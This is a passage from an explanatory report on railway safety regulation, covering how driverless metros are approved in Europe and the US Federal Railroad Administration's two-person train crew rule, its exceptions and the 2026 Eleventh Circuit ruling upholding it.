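The Interoperability Directive does not apply to metros, and member states could also exclude them from the railway safety directive underlying the common safety method. National or local authorities therefore approve most driverless metros under their own rules. The Copenhagen Metro's designers could use conventional standards because its safety functions follow written rules and barriers keep people off the track.

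A main-line company might try to use a driverless metro as its reference system. The comparison would pass the first of the regulation's tests, because metros have a good record in service. On any line with level crossings, it would probably fail the requirement for similar operational and environmental conditions. It could work for a main line with fences, platform doors and no crossings, but the company would then be relying on barriers instead of machine-learned obstacle detection.

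### The US rule on train crews

In April 2024 the Federal Railroad Administration's *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* set a general minimum of two crew members, with exceptions for certain one-person operations that do not pose significant safety risks. The rule covers railways generally, but the dispute over it has mostly been about freight. Self-contained metros are outside the agency's authority, so the Washington Metro's plan to remove operators from the cabs of its Red Line trains does not depend on this rule.

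Large freight companies that want one-person crews must petition the agency and go through a public comment period, according to FreightWaves' *Feds mandate 2-person minimum for most train crews*. The Transportation Trades Department, a federation of transport unions, reports that smaller companies may start using one-person crews by notifying the agency and meeting new safety standards. Trains reports in *FRA issues rule requiring two-person train crews (updated)* that approved companies must report on the operation's safety every year. In April 2026 the agency invited comments on First Coast Railroad's request to run trains with one person, according to PRIA's *One-Person Train Crews* (2026).

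On 11 August 2026 the Eleventh Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, rejected the freight industry's challenge to the rule, which the court summarised as requiring two people on board unless a one-person crew would be at least as safe. FreightWaves' *Federal court upholds challenge to FRA’s two-person rail crew rule* reports, despite its headline, that the judges ruled two to one against the companies and found no merit in any of their arguments.

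One of those arguments was that the agency had ignored the wages companies would save with smaller crews. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, the court gave less weight to these predicted costs partly because the agency might grant special approval for one-person crews. The court also upheld a requirement that trains with one-person crews have an alerter, a device that checks that the driver is responding and applies the brakes if not.

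The ruling concerned whether the agency had acted lawfully, so it is not evidence that two people are safer than one. The Association of American Railroads, which represents the large freight companies, says there is little evidence connecting crew size to safety. The National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1* makes the same argument and says that one-person crews have been operating safely. Unions reply that crew size is fundamentally a safety issue. With so little evidence, the outcome depends largely on which side has the burden of proof. When the agency dropped a similar proposal in 2019, companies still faced no federal minimum crew size. Under the present rule, a large company generally has to keep two people unless it can show that one is safe enough.

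The EU's reference-system test and the US rule, as the court summarized it, both require the new arrangement to be at least as safe as the old one. A European company could compare its machine with a single driver, whereas a large US freight company has to compare a one-person crew with a two-person crew. Britain already runs many passenger trains with the driver as the only crew member. The exceptions in the US rule concern one-person crews, so a train with nobody on board would probably need a waiver or a new rule.

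The Trump administration has defended the current rule, which was issued under President Biden, and won praise from the BLET, a union of locomotive engineers. By 25 September 2026, however, railway groups had asked all the judges of the Eleventh Circuit to rehear the case, according to *Rail Industry Wants Full 11th Circ. To Review FRA Rule* (Curley, 2026). The groups argue that the decision expands the agency's authority and conflicts with Supreme Court precedent.
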